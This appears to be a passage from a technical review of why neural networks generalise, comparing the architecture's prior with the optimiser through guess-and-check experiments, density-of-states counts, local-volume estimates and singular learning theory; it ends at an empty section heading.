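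Sterkenburg also notes that every probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length. If we defined the complexity of f as log₂(1/P(f)), every architecture would favour simple functions by definition, even one that usually produced what we would call noise. The experiments with Boolean functions avoid this circularity because they use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which existed long before anyone applied it to networks. They show that the prior agrees with one independent measure of simplicity, but not that this measure should be preferred to others.

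Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation, and they argue that the word "simplicity" is now used in place of one. PAC-Bayes bounds do not fill this gap, because they hold for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours complicated functions. A bound is tight only if the prior gives the observed labels a high probability, and whether it does depends on the data.

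Mingard and colleagues say that their explanation requires structured data, and note that networks with σ_w = 1 do no better than networks with σ_w = 8 or a random choice when averaged over all possible targets. P(U) directly measures how well the prior matches a given training set, so one can check the match instead of assuming it. The match is clearly good on handwritten digits and much weaker on CIFAR-10.

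It is still unclear why the match exists. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the possibility that the world itself is simple, but find this too general to explain much. They also suggest that people create some of the simplicity when they choose categories and collect data, or that the explanation may differ from one field to another. Engineers probably also contribute to the match by keeping the architectures that work on the problems they care about and abandoning the rest.

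## Testing whether the architecture or the optimiser selects the function

There are two explanations of why a trained network computes a function that generalises. The architecture's prior P(f) may favour such functions so strongly that almost any method of finding weights that fit the data would produce one. Alternatively, most weights that fit the data may generalise badly, and gradient descent may find unusually good ones.

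Under the volume hypothesis, the architecture explains generalisation because, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. If this is correct, we could replace SGD with guess and check, which draws random weights until one setting fits every training example, and get about the same test error. If the optimiser explains generalisation instead, guess and check should do clearly worse, and changing the optimiser's settings should also change the test error, even with the same architecture and data.

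Guess and check is far too slow for ordinary training sets. Uniformly random guesses would label 32 two-class examples correctly with probability 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion, and 600 ten-class examples with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Random networks don't label inputs uniformly at random, so their odds differ, but researchers still have to use tiny training sets or estimate the result indirectly.

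### SGD compared with Bayesian sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. One is P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random weights. The other is the Bayesian posterior probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S), written P(U) in the earlier bound, is the probability that random weights fit S. P_B(f|S) is also the probability that guess and check returns f. If only three functions fit, with prior probabilities of 3%, 1% and 0.01%, guess and check returns them about 74.8%, 24.9% and 0.2% of the time.

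In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify MNIST handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained it on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it classified all of them correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. Those 100 labels defined the function, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. Only about one in 8 × 10²⁴ of these makes three errors or fewer. They repeated the training a million times and counted how often each function appeared.

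They estimated the posterior by drawing a million samples from the Gaussian-process approximation. A function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

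The probabilities also correlated well for convolutional networks on images of clothing, for an LSTM on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior mainly determines which function SGD finds, and that the optimiser has a smaller, "second order" effect.

They suggest that the agreement comes from the huge differences in volume between functions. SGD starts at a random point, so it is more likely to reach a huge region than a tiny one, even if it does not sample in proportion to volume. This argument depends on large differences in volume, and when they randomised 20% of the training labels, the differences shrank and the agreement broke down. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The average error was 5.80% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks,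 so in this case the optimiser made generalisation worse.

Their estimate of the posterior depends on some strong assumptions. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, whose kernel is fixed before training, so it leaves out any benefit from hidden layers that adapt to the data. The main experiment also treated classification as regression, with targets of −1 and 1. This posterior therefore favours functions whose outputs on the training images are close to those targets, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the right sign, however small.

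Mingard and colleagues also used the cross-entropy loss, for which they could condition on correct labels alone. This required a further numerical approximation. The correlation was still strong, but the two probabilities differed more, possibly because of the approximation.

The second-order differences can matter in practice. With cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. The architecture and the data were the same in both cases, so the prior cannot explain the difference.

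### Guess and check with up to 32 examples

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, used guess and check to train LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They used between 2 and 32 training images and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, keeping only the networks that fitted the training images. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, even though LeNet was flexible enough to fit the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images.

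Larger weights can lower the training loss without changing any predicted label, so Chiang and colleagues first normalised the weights in each layer. They then compared networks whose normalised losses fell within the same narrow range. They say in their slides that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most of the networks found by guess and check have a higher loss.

On larger training sets, methods that search by trial and error, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements, also generalised about as well as SGD. These results show that a network trained without gradients can generalise, but the methods are optimisers with their own biases, so the results do not directly test the volume hypothesis.

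Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained 2,000 LeNets to tell 0 from 7 using 16 images. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to its number of inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because it depends only on the predicted labels.

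According to Peleg and Hein, the large initial weights stopped SGD too early. Large weights produce large logits, so the loss almost vanishes as soon as the labels are right. If the correct class leads by 20 logits, for instance, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that lead is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The weights then hardly move, and the decision boundary stays close to the training images. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the images.

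Matching networks by loss also hides part of the optimiser's effect. If SGD generalises better because it finds boundaries further from the training images, comparing only networks whose boundaries are similarly far away removes that advantage. But distance from the boundary did not explain the whole difference. After only one pass through the data, well-initialised SGD reached a similar range of normalised losses to guess and check, and still had better test accuracy at the same loss.

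Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for such small training sets, since SGD moved from typical solutions to better ones.

Making the networks wider improved SGD but left guess and check about the same. It also did not change the probability that random weights fitted the training set. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check improved with width, but that result depended on how they normalised the loss. Peleg and Hein instead divided each network's output by its steepest slope on the training and test images, which gives a better estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. With this normalisation, the accuracy of guess and check at a given loss fell as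 width increased.

Extra layers made guess and check perform worse and made SGD perform either worse or the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with enough data.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the recovery of an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, using a product of weight matrices as the model. This problem is simple enough for proofs. They proved that as the width k grows, guess and check loses its advantage over weights drawn without looking at the data. For normally distributed weights, this advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. They also proved that gradient descent does better in the same setting. As the depth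 d grows, however, guess and check recovers the matrix almost perfectly, with a probability of failure that shrinks like 1/d.

A two-by-two example shows why width and depth have opposite effects. Suppose that we know three entries of a matrix W and want to predict the fourth:

W₁₁ = 2, W₁₂ = 4, W₂₁ = 3, W₂₂ = ?

In a wide model with two weight matrices U and V, each entry is a sum of many random terms:

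W_ij = (1/√k) Σ_r U_ir V_rj

The four entries are approximately normal, like the outputs of a wide network. They are also uncorrelated, because no two of them share both factors of any term, so they are independent in the limit. Knowing three entries then does not help predict the fourth, and guess and check returns a random number for it.

Multiplying many random matrices together stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound with each multiplication until one direction dominates. The product is then close to a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of one another. The second row must be 1.5 times the first, so W₂₂ = 6. If the true matrix has rank one, guess and check will find it.

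The result for wide models probably does not carry over to image classifiers. In the matrix problem, widening the model removes all correlation between the entries. In a wide image network, the outputs for similar images stay correlated, so the training labels still carry information about new images. This may be why Peleg and Hein found that width did not harm guess and check. But the theorems do show that random solutions generalise as well as those found by gradient descent in some cases and not in others.

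### Counting solutions with the Wang–Landau algorithm

Randomly guessing weights until a network fits the training data takes too long with hundreds of examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, instead estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1, so that volume becomes a count of settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings.

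Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that classify A training examples and Q test examples correctly. Physicists call such a count a density of states. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it with a random walk through the weights. It starts with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q) and an update factor f = e ≈ 2.718, and then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
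2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, go back to the previous weights.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by f, and add one to a tally of visits to that pair.
4. When the tally is nearly equal for all pairs, reset it to zero and replace f with √f.

The run ends when f is very close to 1. Suppose that 99.9% of the settings have 70% test accuracy and 0.1% have 80%. An ordinary random walk would spend only one step in a thousand at 80%. Here, each visit to 70% raises the estimate for 70%, which makes the algorithm less likely to accept a return to it. The visits even out once the estimates reach the true ratio of the counts, 999 to 1. Because the walk visits rare combinations as often as common ones, it can measure counts that differ by many orders of magnitude.

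Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped weight settings between walks. They considered only settings with at most five training errors and a test accuracy in a ten-point range around the most common value. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

Among the settings with no training errors, the counts fell steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy. Guess and check would therefore almost always find a setting with close to that accuracy. The table compares this most common accuracy with the test accuracy of full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step.

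| Dataset and network | 30 examples: random / gradient descent | 300 examples: random / gradient descent | 600 examples: random / gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
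| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Gradient descent was more accurate in every case, but its lead was much smaller with 600 examples than with 30. The main exception was the deeper network on MNIST, where the lead grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. With SGD, the lead also grew slightly from 300 to 600 examples in three of the six cases. These increases may be noise, since the accuracy of the trained networks often varied by several points between runs.

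Full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The advantage over random solutions therefore seems to come simply from following the gradient. It does not come from the randomness of SGD's batches, although Keskar and colleagues' explanation of flat minima might suggest that it does.

Pakman and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work a general reason to expect random solutions to improve with more data. If random weights compute the target function with probability p, guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it effectively chooses from at most about 1/p functions. The number of examples it needs therefore grows only with ln(1/p), as in the PAC-Bayes bounds. For p = 10⁻²⁰, about 490 examples are enough to keep the error below 10% with 95% confidence. A simple target can have a fairly large p.

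Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. They point out that whether a solution generalises well depends on the test distribution, so the large volume of good solutions is part of what needs explaining.

### When typical solutions beat SGD

Other density-of-states estimates give more support to the view that the architecture selects the function. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that the most common solutions of a small network had very high test accuracy on a task with spiral-shaped data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the method to house prices, handwritten digits and polymer data. They define the entropy of a set of networks as the logarithm of its volume in parameter space.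 At low training loss, the networks with the highest entropy generalised as well as or better than those that SGD found.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the amount of data, and describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as having large samples. But Yang and colleagues used only 40 training points for the spiral task and 250 images for the digit task, fewer than the 300 with which gradient descent still led by up to 16.6 points on MNIST. Their network for the digit task, however, had only 362 weights, or about 1.4 per image, compared with at least 126 per image in Pakman and colleagues' largest experiments. The amount of data relative to network size may therefore matter more than the amount of data alone, which would also fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage of typical solutions shrank in wider networks.

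The two groups also selected their random networks differently. Pakman and colleagues required only that a network label the training data correctly, whereas Yang and colleagues required low training loss, which is usually stricter.

Networks with equally good test accuracy can differ in how well they retain a task after learning new data. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared high-entropy networks with networks trained by the AdamW optimiser on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

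### Whether training forgets the initial weights

If the prior determines what a network learns, we might expect some trace of the initial weights to survive training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this by multiplying the random initial weights of ResNets by a scale between 0.1 and 2.5. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the test accuracy still depended on that scale. These are the results for a nine-layer ResNet with batches of 128 images:

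| Training method | Difference between best and worst initial scale |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| Standard tuned SGD, with momentum, weight decay and augmentation | 0.0 points |

With the lowest learning rate, SGD reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every initial weight scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. The tuned method reached 94.2% test accuracy at every initial scale.

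Das and colleagues explain forgetting with the two-weight model f(x) = uvx. With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, let r = uv − 1 be the error. A gradient step with learning rate η changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. Working out the squares gives

u′² − v′² = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

If the steps are infinitely small, u² − v² never changes. Training ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0.5, 0.5), and at about (3.02, 0.33) if it starts from (3, 0). With larger steps, u² − v² shrinks slowly. When the error is 1, a single step reduces u² − v² by one millionth of its value if η = 0.001, and by 1% if η = 0.1.

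Weight decay removes the difference much faster, at a rate proportional to η times the strength of the decay. Adam's rate is also proportional to η, not η², because it rescales the step for each weight separately. Das and colleagues found that these rates roughly predicted how quickly the effect of the initial scale faded in the ResNets. For example, raising the strength of weight decay from 0.001 to 0.005 cut the difference in test accuracy from 17.4 points to less than one.

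In the two-weight model, the initial weights affect where training ends on the fibre but not the learned function, so both end points above compute f(x) = x. In the ResNets, the initial scale changed the function as well.

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map. Their experiment does not quite support this. The ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's summed input to a standard size across the batch. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant has almost no effect on its output, so the initial scale should barely change the prior over functions. This differs from the earlier experiments with tanh networks, where larger weights made the prior much worse. The initial scale does change how SGD moves. Making a layer's weights 25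 times larger makes its gradient 25 times smaller, so each SGD step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights.

The 26.5-point difference is therefore good evidence that the optimiser can matter a lot while the prior stays nearly the same. But a training method whose accuracy doesn't depend on the initial scale may still depend on the prior. It might reach the same accuracy from every scale because it always ends at functions that are more probable under the architecture's prior.

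### How much each side explains

One way to compare the contributions of the architecture and the optimiser is to calculate how much of a trained network's accuracy above chance a random solution also achieves. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, chance accuracy is 50%, random solutions found by guess and check reached 82.8%, and SGD reached 96.3%. Random solutions therefore achieved 32.8 of the 46.3 percentage points above chance, or 71%. The last column of the table divides the error rate of random solutions by that of trained networks. Pakman and colleagues' figures are for the base network and full-batch gradient descent.

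| Experiment | Training examples | Share of above-chance accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, two MNIST digits | 16 | 71% | 4.6 |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST | 30 | 38% | 1.7 |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST | 300 | 77% | 2.0 |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST | 600 | 83% | 2.2 |
| Pakman and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 44% | 1.7 |
| Pakman and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 78% | 1.6 |
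| Pakman and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 86% | 1.4 |
| Mingard and colleagues, even and odd MNIST digits | 10,000 | about 100% | 0.9 |

The two measures lead to different conclusions on MNIST. Between 30 and 600 examples, the architecture's share of the accuracy more than doubled, but random solutions went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to 2.2 times as many. Gradient descent's lead in percentage points narrowed partly because both methods were approaching 100% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap narrowed by both measures, which is better evidence for Pakman and colleagues' conclusion.

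For small networks trained on at least a few hundred simple images, the architecture explains most of the improvement over chance. With only 30 examples in ten classes, gradient descent contributes more than half of that improvement. Gradient descent also has a large effect on the remaining errors, which are the ones engineers work to reduce.

How much the architecture contributes is much less certain for larger networks and harder tasks. The count with 600 examples used binary weights, and the comparison with 10,000 relied on infinitely wide networks. On CIFAR-10, Das and colleagues' worst networks still scored 58.6%, where chance is 10%, which suggests that networks can generalise considerably even with poor optimiser settings. But those networks were also trained with SGD, so their accuracy does not show how well random solutions would do.

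## Measuring the volume of weights around a trained network

Guess and check is too slow for networks of realistic size. We can instead estimate how unlikely a successful draw is by measuring how far a trained network's weights can move before its behaviour changes. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) use "local volume" for the size of the region in which the behaviour stays the same.

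### A region of nearly unchanged outputs

Scherlis and Belrose define local volume as the probability that weights drawn from the initialisation distribution fall inside a region around the trained weights. The region contains every weight setting reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without the KL divergence exceeding a threshold, usually 0.01 nats. This divergence is measured between the trained network's outputs and those of the network with altered weights, averaged over a set of inputs. The probability is finite even though redundant weights can make the region's ordinary volume infinite.

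The outputs determine where the region ends, but its size also depends on how the weights encode the function. In the model f(x) = uvx, suppose we treat any slope between 0.9 and 1.1 as unchanged. The regions around (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then have the same area, because multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 maps the first onto the second. If the initial weights are standard normal, however, the region around (10, 0.1) is over 10,000 times less probable, because u is above 4.4 everywhere inside it. Moving along the fibre therefore changes the local volume under this distribution, but not P(f).

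### Estimating the volume from random directions

For a network with n weights, the basic method is:

1. Choose a random direction u in parameter space.
2. Move along it from the trained weights, and use a binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the threshold.
3. Repeat for many directions and average r(u)ⁿ.

The ordinary volume is

V = (Aₙ/n) · E[r(u)ⁿ]

where Aₙ is the surface area of a unit sphere in n dimensions. In two dimensions A₂ = 2π, which gives the familiar πr² for a circle. To get a probability, Scherlis and Belrose integrate the density of the initial weights along each line instead.

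The formula is correct on average, but with any practical number of directions its estimate is almost always far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100. A random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit the distance to the boundary to about 1.4. The true volume is that of a sphere of radius 10, the geometric mean of the radii, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^850. A practical sample almost never includes the directions that would correct it.

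Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem with importance sampling, which samples long directions more often and then corrects for this. They stretch each random direction along the weights that affect the output least. They identify those weights from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores. The correction keeps the estimate right on average, and the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. If two ways of stretching give very different estimates, the larger is almost certainly closer to the true volume.

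On a network with 4,810 weights, using the full Hessian to choose the stretching worked hardly better than not stretching at all, but using only its diagonal worked much better. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and had no firm explanation.

### Pythia and a poisoned image classifier

Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights, has an estimated local volume of about 1 in 10^(360 million). Reordering the hidden units would give other regions of the same volume, but including them would barely change the exponent, since even a thousand layers of 512 units have only about 10^(1.2 million) orderings.

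The negative logarithm of the local volume measures how much information it takes to specify the network. For Pythia 31M, this is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. Either the method still greatly underestimates the volume, or training has moved many weights to values that are very unlikely at initialisation. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

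Comparing volumes between networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" version with an extra loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's early in training and fell below it at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's validation loss also began to diverge from its loss on the poisoned set.

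The difference was visible even in the divergence on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. This is a good argument for examining the weights, since small changes to them revealed a difference that the outputs on those images did not. However, poisoning is an unusual way to make a network generalise badly. The extra loss term may also make the outputs more fragile by forcing the network to treat similar images differently.

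The volumes are too small to explain generalisation by themselves. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so listing the labels of its 50,000 training images takes 50,000 decimal digits, while specifying the classifier to within its estimated local volume takes millions. A PAC-Bayes bound based on these estimates would therefore guarantee nothing.

### How volume changes with the amount of data

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko found that training on more data produces smaller volumes, whereas one might expect larger ones if networks with larger volumes generalise better. They measured the region around a network in which the training loss stays below 0.1, using 500 random directions and ordinary volume.

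They trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured all the regions using the loss on the same small subset. When the subset was 60 MNIST images, the networks trained on only those images had the largest regions. Networks trained on all 60,000 images also fitted the 60 but had much smaller regions, although their test accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 67.5% for the networks trained on 60. Greater confidence in the 60 training labels may account for part of the difference.

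Fan and colleagues conclude that the better networks exist in the small dataset's loss landscape but take up too little of it for gradient descent to find them. Adding data raises the loss of the poorer networks above the threshold, so the better ones occupy the largest remaining regions. This fits the volume hypothesis but contradicts the idea that flatter minima always generalise better.

For image datasets, the largest distance r the weights could move before reaching the threshold followed a power law, r ∝ D^α, where D is the number of training examples. The last column of the table shows how much of this distance would remain after a thousandfold increase in data, calculated from the fitted exponent.

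| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data | Exponent α | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.18 | 28% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 70.5% | 99.1% | −0.09 | 55% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 63.9% | 88.2% | −0.37 | 8% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 52.8% | −0.34 | 10% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 23.0% | 75.5% | −0.23 | 20% |

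For a network with 100,000 weights, shrinking every distance to 28% of its original value divides the volume by about 10^55,000. The larger dataset does not necessarily give a worse guarantee, though. Specifying the fully connected MNIST network takes about 0.55 more digits per weight, but PAC-Bayes bounds divide the total number of digits by the number of examples, which is a thousand times larger.

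Mislabelled data reduced the volume more than the same amount of correctly labelled data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set noticeably shrank it. Most small regions therefore seem to contain networks that generalise badly, so searching for sharp minima would be a poor way to replace missing data.

The pattern did not always hold on a spiral classification task and on modular arithmetic. Networks trained on large datasets sometimes had smaller regions than networks trained on even more data, though the differences were no larger than those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these small regions that together they fill a large volume.

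In their grokking experiment, Fan and colleagues found that the volume shrank steadily throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Han and colleagues, in which the minimum became flatter as generalisation began. Both experiments used modular arithmetic, but on different networks and with different measures. Han and colleagues' relative flatness covers only the last layer, whereas Fan and colleagues measured how far all the weights could move.

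### The learning coefficient

A local volume depends on the chosen threshold. The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the threshold approaches zero. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. In the simplest case,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant. The loss here is the expected loss on the whole data distribution, not on a particular training set. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a local version for the neighbourhood of a single weight setting. These examples each have two weights:

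| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume left when ε falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1/16 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1/2 |

When the loss is quadratic in every direction, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights. A direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ, and one along which the loss rises as the fourth power adds 1/4. A low λ therefore means that many weight settings near the minimum work almost as well. Halving an already small error requires about λ more bits to specify the weights.

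Lau and colleagues prove that λ, unlike curvature, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. In the uvx model, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the fibre uv = 1, even though the largest curvature ranges from 2 to arbitrarily high values. λ therefore avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against raw sharpness.

The local learning coefficient λ belongs to a weight setting, not to a function. Take f(x) = w₁w₂²x, with the zero function as the target. The settings (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute zero, but λ is 1/2 at the first and 1/4 at the second. One way to assign a value to the function is to use the smallest λ among all the weight settings that compute it. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the lowest local value in a region determines the coefficient of the whole region.

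Where several branches of the fibre cross, the formula gains a logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The integer m is called the multiplicity. For the zero function in the uvx model, λ is 1/2 everywhere on the two axes, but m is 2 at the origin, where they cross, and 1 elsewhere on them. The origin therefore has more nearby volume than other points on the axes.

Scherlis and Belrose found no sign of a reduced λ when they varied their threshold ε. The volume around Pythia 31M shrank roughly as ε^(n/2), as it would if none of the model's n weights were redundant. They suggest this may result from using KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the Gaussian prior. The sampling method could also produce this result. Along almost any random direction, the divergence initially grows with the square of the distance, so the distance r at which it reaches ε is proportional to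 √ε, and rⁿ is proportional to ε^(n/2). Only directions exactly within the fibre behave differently, and random sampling almost never picks one.

### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the weights. After seeing n examples, it gives each weight setting a posterior probability proportional to

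φ(w)·e^(−nLₙ(w))

where φ is the prior density and Lₙ is the average loss on the examples. To compare regions of parameter space, the theory uses the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of this expression integrated over a region. A region with lower free energy has a higher posterior probability. Near a minimum w*, the free energy is approximately

F = n·Lₙ(w*) + λ ln n

with a remainder that grows no faster than ln ln n. The λ ln n term comes from the volume formula. With n examples, weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum fit almost equally well. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, and minus its logarithm is λ ln n.

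Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30. The learner selects the first region up to about 19,800 examples, because the second region's better fit does not yet make up for its smaller volume. With more data it switches to the second, a change researchers call a phase transition. The neglected terms could move the switching point considerably.

Watanabe's theorems also connect λ to performance on new data. If we draw one network from the posterior and test it on fresh examples, its expected loss is called the Gibbs generalisation error, and for large n it is approximately

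G = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the model can reach, and n is the number of training examples. The singular fluctuation, ν, reflects how much the losses on individual examples vary as the weights vary within the posterior. If L₀ = 0.2, λ = 300 and ν = 200, the expected loss is 0.25 with 10,000 examples and 0.21 with 50,000.

In regular statistical models, λ is half the number of weights, so the formula penalises every extra weight. In neural networks λ can be much smaller, which allows a large network to generalise well. But the formula describes Bayesian learning with a large amount of data, whereas engineers train a single network with SGD.

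### Estimating λ in large networks

Calculating λ exactly takes advanced algebraic geometry even for small networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by perturbing the trained weights. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small gradient step towards lower loss, pulls the weights back towards their trained values w*, and adds random noise. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n/ln n) × (average loss of the perturbed networks − loss at w*)

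With 10,000 examples, n/ln n is about 1,086. If the perturbations raise the average loss from 0.10 to 0.15, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.05, or about 54. The method works because the random movement reaches further in flatter directions, so each direction with quadratic loss adds about 1/2 to the estimate, whatever its curvature.

Lau and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate in linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true λ is known. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate, lowering the batch size or increasing the momentum reduced the estimated λ and raised test accuracy. The training loss was close to zero in most cases, so it could not have revealed the difference. These results support a link between λ and generalisation, although the training settings may have affected each separately.

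Daniel Murfet, a co-author of that paper, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that there was "basically no idea" whether the estimates are accurate for language models. Murfet trusted changes in λ̂ during training more than its absolute value. In a transformer with three million weights, those changes helped divide training into four or five stages that were mostly not visible in the loss curve.

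Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that more recent work has applied the method to much larger models, including Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and a reward model with 9 billion. In their own experiments on Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull towards the trained weights strong enough to preserve the predictions almost entirely determined the estimate.

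Ji and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of the pull. If r is the distance that it allows, μ is the curvature in some direction and τ is the multiplier on the loss (n/ln n above), that direction contributes

½ · τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

The contribution is 0.495 when τr²μ = 100, close to the full 1/2, and 0.005 when τr²μ = 0.01. The estimate therefore counts the directions that are stiff enough to matter on the chosen scale.

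They then restricted the perturbations to a region where predictions stayed the same and studied how Pythia-1B learned to close nested brackets. For 144 attention heads and other components at 154 points in training, they compared the curvature of the loss with the effect of removing that component's output. Changes in curvature and in this effect had a median rank correlation of 0.51 after controlling for other factors. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so curvature was less useful for identifying when a particular component began to matter.

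### The exchange between Skalse and Murfet

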